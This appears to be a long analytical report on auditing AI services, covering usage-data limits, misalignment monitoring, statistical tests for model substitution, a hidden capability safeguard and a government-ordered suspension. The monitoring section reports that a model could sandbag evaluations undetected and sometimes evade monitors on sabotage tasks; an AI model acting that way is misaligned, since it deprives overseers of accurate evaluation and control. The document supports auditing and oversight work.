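| Requirement | Automated driving | The claim about Claude |
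| --- | --- | --- |
| Construct: the measure matches the ability | Disengagements are not the same as safety | Coverage measures use, with half weight for collaboration |
| Exposure: the opportunities are known | Crash counts need a mileage figure | Nobody knows how often workers had each task and could have used Claude |
| Domain: the claim stays within the conditions studied | Results depend on roads, weather and traffic | The data cover Claude, not ChatGPT or other models |
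| Capture: the recording process is documented | Companies differ in what they can report | Claude labels the tasks, and rare ones count as zero |
| Governance: others can check the result | The operator holds the mileage data | Anthropic holds the logs and chose the weights |

The claim does poorly on most rows, but Anthropic's figures are still useful for its narrower purpose of tracking which jobs AI is reaching. That tracking requires a consistent method. California's changes to its reporting rules complicate comparisons over time. Similarly, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling in June 2026 and added a new classifier, so differences between its March and June reports may partly reflect the change in method.

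The governance requirement is the hardest to meet because the organization with the best data often has the most to gain from the result. The best evidence on Waymo's safety that Lin and colleagues discuss is a study that compares crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. The study depended on Waymo's mileage records and involved the company. Lin and colleagues would let operators take part in such studies, but recommend open methods, controlled access to the data and independent replication.

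Their paper is conceptual and has no data of its own, and they acknowledge that its use outside driving needs more research. The contract also doesn't specify how closely conditions must match for a comparison to be good enough. It is still a useful checklist, especially if a developer applies it before release, since nobody can recover information the service never recorded.

### What monitoring can record

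Developers also collect records when they monitor their services for harmful behaviour. OpenAI runs misalignment monitoring, which looks for the model acting against its instructions or limits, on all tool-using activity in Astra's external deployment. Because the monitoring covers all of this activity, the company could in principle report the number of flagged actions per million tool calls, but it did not give such a rate in its launch overview.

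A count of flags also depends on how well the monitor works. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI interprets this as better alignment, which its other tests support. But it found that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

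If a monitor caught 90% of one model's misbehaviour and 45% of another's, the second would receive half as many flags for the same conduct. OpenAI could correct for this by planting known incidents in the traffic for each model and reporting the share its monitor catches.

Live monitoring catches only what the developer already knows to look for, so later investigations need stored records. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models such as Fable 5, if the company learned of an attack 40 days after it began, the records from the first ten days would normally be gone. The security customers exempt from the rule probably do some of the most advanced cyber work with these models, and that work may leave the fewest records to study.

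Under a zero-retention contract, the provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. Automated systems can still screen each request and add to a running total, but nobody can later check a disputed label or reclassify the conversations with a better method.

Usage data can also miss customers who reach a model through a cloud reseller. OpenAI also offers Astra through Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock, and its overview doesn't specify how monitoring works there. Anthropic's Economic Index counts only API traffic that goes directly through Anthropic. If banks and hospitals tend to buy Claude from their existing cloud provider, the index will understate its use in finance and medicine. Some studies leave out the developer's own products. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) excludes Codex and the enterprise and education versions of ChatGPT,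 so it understates use at work, as OpenAI acknowledges.

There is no central record of how downloaded weights are used. Companies that host an open-weight model for others may have logs, but these do not cover a laboratory that runs a copy on its own computers. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one copy may serve thousands of people and another may never run. Researchers would have to survey the organizations that use such models or persuade them to share their logs, and the users of most concern for safety are the least likely to agree.

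## Can an outsider tell which model answered?

Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the advertised name without saying so. For example, a company that hosts an open-weight model can serve a cheaper one under the same name, and its customers may never notice because they see only text. An announced fallback, like Fable 5's switch to Opus 4.8, is not model substitution.

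Providers have ordinary reasons to do it. A smaller model needs less computing, and a busy service may reroute requests to whichever version has spare capacity. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat the auditor's problem as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the provider is honest:

H₀: P_service(y | x) = P_advertised(y | x) for all the prompts x that the auditor cares about

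A language model chooses its words partly at random, giving answer y to prompt x with probability P(y | x). An honest service can therefore give different answers to the same prompt. A single odd answer is weak evidence, so the auditor has to compare samples of answers. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest service, and its power is how often it flags a dishonest one.

A service can depart from the null hypothesis in several ways:

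- Full replacement sends every request to another model, for example one with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.
- Partial substitution sends only a share ρ of requests to the other model, so the auditor sees the mixture (1 − ρ) × P_advertised + ρ × P_substitute.
- Quantization keeps the model but stores its weights at lower precision, such as 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16.
- Changed instructions leave the weights alone and add hidden text to the user's prompt.

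The obvious ways to tell which model answered work poorly. Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, but a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama usually defeated this check. Models answered questions about their own size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A classifier trained on 10,000 answers from each version was about 50% accurate at telling 8-bit models from the originals, about the same as guessing. Benchmarks hardly helped either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognize published benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

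### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a distance between distributions called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The auditor sends the service a set of prompts, collects about ten answers to each, and collects as many from a trusted copy of the model. In their main experiment, the prompts were 25 snippets of Wikipedia text for the model to continue. The auditor then measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are:

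k(y, y′) = number of positions at which y and y′ have the same token

MMD = average k within the trusted sample + average k within the service's sample − 2 × average k between the two samples

Suppose that, on average, two trusted answers match at 12 positions, two of the service's answers match at 14, and a trusted answer and a service answer match at 11. The MMD is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both samples came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

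To test whether an MMD of 4 is more than chance would produce, the auditor can pool the answers, then shuffle them into two new groups and recalculate the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If 1% of the shuffles give an MMD of 4 or more, the p-value is 0.01.

In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and watermarked ones (whose text carries a hidden statistical mark). It almost always detected when one model had been replaced with another, though its power fell to about 75% for closely related models such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

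Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each is one model at one provider) that served four Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged 11, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication. The code and data are public.

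A flagged endpoint may still be as capable as the original. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but they looked less varied than the original's, which a different sampling setting could explain. Across endpoints, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how far coding accuracy differed from the original's. A buyer whose endpoint is flagged therefore still needs to test its capability.

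Partial substitution weakens the method considerably. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the genuine answers with 8-bit ones, the test's power fell to about 5%, which a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reach by chance. For smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. Both results are far below the median of 77.4%, perhaps because the median also covers 4-bit models and watermarks, which should be easier to detect.

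### Ranking one answer per prompt

The MMD test repeats each prompt several times, which a provider could notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by asking the service 100 ordinary user questions once each. The auditor's own copy of the model answers each question 100 times.

Each answer gets a score. At every token, the auditor looks up where that token stood in the trusted model's list of likely next tokens, with 1 for the most likely, and then averages the logarithms of these ranks. A predictable answer scores low and a surprising one scores high. The auditor then places the service's answer among the 100 trusted ones:

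r = (number of trusted answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the advertised model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the trusted ones, so over many prompts the values of r spread evenly between 0 and 1. Answers from another model tend to bunch up, often near 1 because the trusted model finds them surprising. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness:

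ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value of r. With 100 prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995, and the sum is the total of the squared distances between these and the sorted values of r. The auditor flags the service if ω² is above the level that an honest service would stay below 95% of the time.

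Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from 0% to 100% and averaged the power over that range. They gave the MMD test the same number of API calls.

| Altered model | Rank test, average power | MMD test, average power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
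| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hidden jailbreak instructions (six cases) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Both tests allow 5% false alarms, so a value of 0.05 means the test detected nothing beyond false alarms. The rank test is better on most rows, but neither test detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Hidden jailbreak instructions change the text so much that either test usually detects them.

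Zhu and colleagues did not try the rank test against a provider who knows how it works. Such a provider could use the substitute model only for prompts where its answers would look typical.

### Counting the answers that don't fit

Both tests compare the service with one standard configuration of the model. Honest providers differ in temperature (the randomness in choosing each word), repetition penalties and default instructions, and they seldom document these choices. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the broader null hypothesis that some legitimate configuration of the advertised model produced the answers.

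Their method relies on a difference in pattern. An honest setting makes all of a provider's answers a little more or less surprising, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that stand out from the rest. The auditor runs each answer through a trusted copy of the model and calculates:

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

For the token at position t, sₜ is its surprisal (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of surprisal under the model's distribution at that position. So z measures, in standard deviations, how much more surprising the answer is than a typical one.

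The auditor recalculates z for temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the shift from honest settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still have a z above 3.

To set the threshold, the auditor runs the model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each one, the auditor finds the count that 95% of honest audits stay within. The threshold is the largest of these counts. The thresholds were between 5 and 8 answers in a batch of 200. If z were exactly normally distributed, an honest batch would contain about 0.3 such answers, so the thresholds allow generously for honest variation.

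Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses, including answers from 26 endpoints that they classed as honest. Seventeen of these served Qwen3.8-27B and nine served Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate among them was 0.069, the next highest was 0.035, and the other 24 never exceeded 0.017. But the researchers classed these endpoints as honest based on the providers' own documentation and a short check that the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting. If one of the 26 was secretly substituting another model, the study would have counted a failure to detect it as a correct result.

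For the power estimates, they mixed answers from known substitutes into genuine ones. The table gives the power against 10% substitution with 200 requests.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from a third-party host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
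| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The power is at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. All three exceptions involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. On long answers, the method caught that release fairly often when a third party hosted it, but never when its developer hosted it. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted, the power against the developer's version was only 0.07. This is a serious gap because an older release is a natural choice for a provider who wants to save money discreetly.

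The rank test and the MMD test both had zero power against 10% substitution in the same study. That comparison probably exaggerates their weakness, because Mei and colleagues adapted and recalibrated both tests to allow the same range of honest settings. With their original calibration, the tests would detect more substitution but also flag honest providers more often.

API-TAIL treats 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate configurations, so it does not test for quantization. Endpoints that openly served 4-bit models nearly always passed on short answers, but one provider that documents adding its own system prompt triggered an alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

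### What the auditor needs

| Test | Reference | Requests to the service | Known weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD | Trusted answers to the same prompts | About 250 | Partial substitution, 8-bit weights, providers that spot repeated prompts |
| Rank test | The model's weights, 100 local answers per prompt | 100 | 8-bit weights, small substituted shares |
| API-TAIL | The model's weights, a list of legitimate settings | 200 | Close older releases, quantization |

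Outsiders do not have the weights of Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot use the rank test or API-TAIL on them. The MMD test needs only answers, so an auditor could compare a cloud reseller's Claude with Anthropic's own API, or this month's answers with last month's. If the test found a difference, it would not show which of the two was the advertised model. If the developer has served an altered model since launch, an outsider has no trustworthy reference to compare it with.

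Some APIs also return the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, which are more informative than text. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic returned none. These probabilities vary somewhat with hardware and software. Even with randomness switched off, the hosted models Cai and colleagues tried never exactly reproduced the output of local copies over 100 queries, so an exact match is too strict a standard.

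### Proof from the hardware

Cai and colleagues consider hardware attestation the most robust answer. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that protects its code and data from tampering. The hardware provides a measurement of the software and weights loaded there, which the user compares with a published fingerprint of the advertised model. Unlike a statistical test, this detects a switch to 8-bit weights or an older release as reliably as any other substitution, since any change to the weights changes the fingerprint.

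The protected environment appears to slow a model only modestly. On one Nvidia H100 chip running Llama 3 8B with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced throughput by 2.9% and increased the time to the first token by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 15%. These figures may not hold for a frontier model, which is much larger and runs on many chips.

The larger obstacle is that providers have to take part. They need suitable chips and software that outsiders can inspect, and someone has to publish reliable fingerprints. Users also have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. Unless the proof covers each answer, a provider could attest one server and send some traffic to another.

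For a closed model, a fingerprint would show that the weights are the same as last month, but not what they can do. It also wouldn't reveal a hidden instruction unless the attested software included the code that adds it.

Cryptography can in principle provide proof without special chips, but it has been far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model.

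Other proposals require less from the provider. *DiFR* (2025) describes checks where the auditor and the provider share the random seed used to pick the model's words. The auditor can then check individual word choices against a trusted copy of the model, whereas the MMD and rank tests can only compare distributions.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put a watermark in the short reasoning summaries that some services show beside their answers. The auditor assigns each model a secret list of words, and a small add-on makes the model use them slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor then counts them:

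Z = (listed words in the summary − expected number) / standard deviation

This method needs the provider's cooperation during set-up but no access to its servers afterward. It verifies only the summary, so a provider could write the summary with the advertised model and the answer with a cheaper one.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

These methods help little when the developer itself alters the service, as Fable 5 shows. At launch, the model's safeguard for frontier AI development, which covered requests such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips, worked without notifying users. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes three techniques from the original system card: prompt modification, which changes the instructions; steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it runs; and parameter-efficient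 fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights. Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

AI researchers protested within hours. The former White House adviser Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Fortune). Anthropic apologized and announced the switch to a visible fallback within about two days of the release.

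*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. This argument is sound but incomplete, because hiding the limits from evaders also hides them from honest customers and auditors. A researcher who got a poor answer about training infrastructure had no way to know whether the model could have answered better.

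The 0.03% figure was a forecast made at launch for the hidden version only. Anthropic removed it from the revised card without replacing it. The share is probably higher for the visible version, since the company told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Taking the forecast at face value, an auditor can work out how many requests it takes to meet the safeguard at all. If each random request has a probability p of being affected, the chance that at least one of n requests is affected is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance:

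n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0003) ≈ 10,000

On average, three of those 10,000 answers would be affected, and the auditor would not know which ones. According to the longer quotation in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected Claude to keep responding helpfully while the measures were active, so the answers might have looked normal. API-TAIL would not have found them either, even with Fable 5's weights. It tolerates at least five odd answers in every 200, and only about 6% of 200-answer batches would contain any affected answers.

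Average performance is even less informative. Suppose the safeguard cut the success rate on affected tasks from 80% to 60%. The average over random traffic would fall by 0.006 percentage points. An auditor would have to score about 700 million tasks with the safeguard and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If all the tasks came from the affected topic and triggered the safeguard, about 80 of each would be enough.

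The auditor should therefore send requests about the suspected topic. If half of all requests about training infrastructure triggered the safeguard, five such requests would have a 97% chance of triggering it at least once. Based on Anthropic's figures, rates like this seem to have been possible for some customers. If the affected organizations accounted for all the affected requests and sent no more traffic than average, at least 30% of their requests would have been affected. If they sent ten times the average, the share would still be at least 3%, a hundred times the overall rate.

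Targeted probes still need a comparison, and no outsider had a copy of Fable 5 without the safeguard. An auditor could instead disguise the topic by writing the same programming problem in two versions, one about training a language model and one about simulating the weather, and assigning them at random. If the model did clearly worse on the first version, that would be good evidence of a topic-based limit. If it did equally well on both, the classifier might have flagged both versions or neither. The auditor could also compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. If Fable 5's lead disappeared only on frontier AI tasks, that might also point to the safeguard, although the model could simply be weaker at those tasks.

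Probes are also easier to analyse when the model has to choose from a short list. *AgentProv* (2026) applies this to agents by presenting prepared situations in which the model must pick a tool, then comparing how often the service and the trusted reference pick each one. The MMD then reduces to the sum of the squared differences between these frequencies. With enough samples, this test will detect any difference in tool choice, but it will miss a limit that affects only the quality of the work.

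### Faults that nobody intended

A service can also get worse by accident. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem of three infrastructure bugs that had degraded Claude's answers in August and early September. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and, after a routine load-balancing change, 16% in the worst hour.

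By the same formula, about 370 random requests would have given a 95% chance of encountering the bug in its first weeks, and 18 would have been enough in the worst hour. The requests would have needed to come from separate conversations, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same faulty server. Recognizing the bug was harder than encountering it. Anthropic acknowledged that its own evaluations had missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

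Some faults look like dishonesty. Zhu and colleagues mention a bug report that LM Studio, a program for running models, ignored the model name in a request to its server when only one model was running. They also tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's hosted service, and the MMD test flagged it every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the MMD test flagged it only 21% of the time. The rank test had rarely flagged it even before the fix, so running two tests can keep an auditor from making a false accusation.

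A fault may also lie outside the model and its servers. Goldman reports that earlier in 2026 developers complained about changes Anthropic had quietly made to Claude Code, which they said made the tool worse. If the changes affected only the harness, testing the model through the API would not have revealed the problem. To measure what Claude Code users get, an auditor has to send the probes through Claude Code.

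## How quickly can access change?

On June 12, 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, all its customers lost access within about five hours of a letter from the US government. Google Cloud's product page had listed the model's retirement as "not sooner than June 8, 2027", but such dates apply only to planned retirement, not to suspension.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The letter immediately put both models under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*.

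| Date and Eastern time (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11, night | Amazon calls officials about its bypass of the safeguards |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | By phone, the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
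| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter |
| June 12, 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The 90-minute deadline comes from a single unnamed source at the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter but doesn't mention the phone call. If the source is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before Anthropic had anything in writing, and users kept access to the model for about another seven hours.

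The time when calls began to fail is less clear. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notice, has a time stamp equivalent to 8:50 p.m. Eastern. According to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Amazon's cloud service posted a notice 36 minutes later saying Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. Axios puts the loss of access at about 10 p.m. Most users therefore probably lost Fable 5 between three and a half and five hours after the letter. GitHub (2026) suspended the model in its Copilot coding assistant the same day, so the order also affected people who used Fable 5 through another company's product.

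*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 came back first, for over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The exact time of Fable 5's return is uncertain. The blog Build Fast with AI (2026) gives 3:31 p.m. Eastern on July 1, but Bove's article, which Fortune published at 12:20 p.m., describes access as already restored.

Anthropic restored its own products first and promised to re-enable the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, found the model already answering on Amazon's service on July 1. However, requests through Amazon's "global profile", which can send work to any of several regions, failed with a server error from one region and a data-retention error from another. Classmethod could not identify the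 cause of either error. When a cloud customer regained access thus depended on the route its software used.

### Speed

Four measures describe a change of this kind:

- Time to revoke is the time from a decision to withdraw access until the affected users have lost it.
- Time to restore is the time from that loss until the users have access again.
- Share affected is the number of users who lost access, divided by the number who had it.
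- Precision is the share of the users cut off who had to be.

The time to revoke access depends on the starting point. It was about a day from Amazon's first call, including the time the government needed to decide, and under five hours from the letter. The shorter figure mostly reflects how fast Anthropic could act. The technical step may have been much quicker, since the company presumably had to read the letter and take legal advice first.

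Restoring access took nearly 19 days. The controls were in force for about 18 of them, while Anthropic negotiated with the government and trained a new classifier. Anthropic restored access about a day after the government lifted the controls.

The public had access to Fable 5 for about three of the 22 days from its release to its restoration, or 14% of the time. From June 9 to September 1, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the figure was about 77%, ignoring short outages. Because the percentage depends heavily on the period, a report on availability should also give the dates of each interruption.

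Artificial Analysis had ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index at launch. For nearly three weeks, anyone who chose a model by that ranking would have chosen one that no customer could use. Opus 4.8, which scored only about 3.5 points lower, was still available, and this limited the practical loss. Averaged over the 22 days, the best publicly available Claude model scored about three points lower than Fable 5. Users whose tasks depended on Fable 5's particular strengths lost more than this.

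The share affected was 100% for both models, but the number of people affected is harder to establish. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure describes how many people could have used Fable 5, but far fewer may have done so in three days. In GitHub Copilot, for example, business customers could use the model only if an administrator had switched it on.

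Status pages are a poor source for these measures. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) reproduces a notice from Netlify, a web-hosting company whose gateway passes requests on to Claude. Netlify reported the failure more than seven hours after Anthropic's notice and marked the incident as resolved on June 15, while Fable 5 was still offline. Using the length of the incident to measure the suspension would have given two days instead of 19.

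Regular test requests are more reliable. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* describes a monitor that sends requests every five minutes through Anthropic's API and through OpenRouter, a reseller. If its operators keep the results, they can date a shutdown on each route to within five minutes. They must also distinguish a withdrawal from an ordinary fault. On June 23, for instance, several Claude models had elevated error rates, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). If Opus 4.8 fails at the same moment as Fable 5, the likely cause is an outage.

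### Precision

Accounts of the letter differ slightly on who had to lose access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside the country. Anthropic says the order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those it employs. An American working in Paris would have lost access only under Axios' description.

Suppose a model has 600 users abroad and 400 in the United States, 50 of them foreign nationals. As Axios describes the order, it covers 650 of these users. Completeness, the share of those 650 who lose access, matters as much as precision, because a company that misses some of them has broken the order.

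| Method (invented example) | Users cut off | Precision | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut off everyone | 1,000 | 65% | 100% |
| Cut off everyone abroad | 600 | 100% | 92% |
| Check each user's nationality | 650 | 100% | 100% |

Anthropic cut off everyone, which was the only quick way to comply with the order. Blocking by location is also quick, but it would have left the 50 foreign nationals in the United States with access, along with anyone abroad who disguised their location. Checking nationality would have taken longer than the order allowed. A developer that already verifies its users could cut off fewer people, though a photo of an ID is not always enough, since a US driver's licence, for example, doesn't prove citizenship.

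Knowing its customers helped Anthropic with Mythos 5. Every user belonged to an approved organization, so the government could readmit a named set of them four days before it lifted the controls for everyone else. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had also made a much narrower cut before, revoking Mythos access in a case involving one global telecom company, without any threat of export controls.

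Precision in this sense compares the people who lost access with the people the order covered. It doesn't measure how well the order targeted the danger. The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and presumably almost none of the foreign users knew of it. A perfect nationality check would have cut off millions of harmless people and left an American attacker with access. To judge the order itself, an evaluator would have to estimate how many of the people it covered posed a risk and how much the bypass would have helped them.

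### Changes with notice

Most changes in access are slower.

| Change (2026) | Announced or begun | Effective | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | June 12, 5:21 p.m. | June 12, about 10 p.m. | Under 5 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from preview to public release | June 26 | July 9 | 13 days |
| Retirement of six models from GitHub Copilot | July 31 | September 1 | 32 days |
| End of OpenAI's models in Cursor | August 28 | November 12 (proposed) | 76 days |

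Access to GPT-5.6 Sol widened after 13 days. Until then, its scores described a product that hardly anyone could buy. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, had the model at first. OpenAI promised broader access only "in the coming weeks", so other companies couldn't plan around a date.

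For the Copilot retirements, GitHub (2026) suggested a replacement for each model and let individual subscribers on annual plans keep Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a month's notice, a customer can test both models on its own tasks and compare the results. After a sudden suspension, customers can't make this comparison and evaluators can't repeat their tests on the old model. GitHub's notice applies only to Copilot, so a customer could still look for the retired models elsewhere.

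Cursor is a code editor whose users can choose among models from several developers. After SpaceX acquired it, OpenAI decided to end its contract with Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company could not be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, and says it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for.

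A cut-off can have more or less effect than its date suggests. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic, according to Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition*. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that developers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys. For these developers, the change affects billing and convenience more than capability. However, IDC also reports that Cursor loses its contractual access to future models such as GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI withheld new models as soon as it gave notice, Cursor's built-in selection fell behind OpenAI's own products long before November.

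### Changes behind the same name

A developer can also change what users get by retuning a classifier, without withdrawing or renaming anything. Between June and August, Anthropic offered at least four different services under the name "Fable 5" as it revised its safeguards on AI development, cybersecurity and biology.

If access changes during a test, the score may match neither the earlier service nor the later one. If Mercor had run half of its Observability tasks before the suspension and half after, Fable 5 would have scored about 60%, midway between its actual scores on the two dates.

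Evaluators should report a safeguard version as well as a date with each score. Developers could number each safeguard configuration and return the number with every answer. Until they do, evaluators can send the service a fixed set of borderline but harmless requests every day. With about 200 requests a day, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share blocked from 10% to 20% between one day and the next, at a 5% false-alarm rate. A daily test would raise a false alarm about every 20 days, so evaluators should repeat the test before they report a change.

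Prices and limits can change just as fast. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic included it in most subscriptions for up to half of the weekly usage limit and planned to charge extra for it after July 7. The company evidently extended the offer. On July 17, a fault kept users from selecting the model in the Claude app. Anthropic fixed it in 71 minutes and announced that Fable 5 was available again "without usage credits, as expected", according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026).

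The terms changed again three days later. Max and Team Premium subscribers kept Fable 5 at half of their limits, but Pro and Team Standard subscribers had to pay with usage credits and received a one-time credit of $100. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) argues that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had made Anthropic's original plan to remove the model from subscriptions untenable. A Pro subscriber who had spent the $100 and would not pay more lost access to Fable 5, although its weights and safeguards had not changed.

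### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because it and its cloud partners controlled every computer that ran the model. A developer that publishes weights for download can delete the file from its own page, but not from other people's machines. Suppose 1,000 people download a model before the developer tries to withdraw it, and each has a 1% chance of posting a copy elsewhere. The chance that none of them does is about 0.004%, so the time to revoke access is effectively infinite.

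A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt or receives a letter like the one Anthropic received. But the hospital also keeps any flaw in the model's safeguards. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 before restoring access, whereas the developer of a downloaded model can only offer a corrected version, which users may not install.

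DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its weights, released a policy on release decisions on December 3, 2026. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or API does not authorize the company to publish the weights. DeepSeek rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The levels below come from Inc. Russia's account.

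| Level | Capability in a risk area | Requirements for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open models, below the leading closed ones | Further risk assessment, approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly release in stages |
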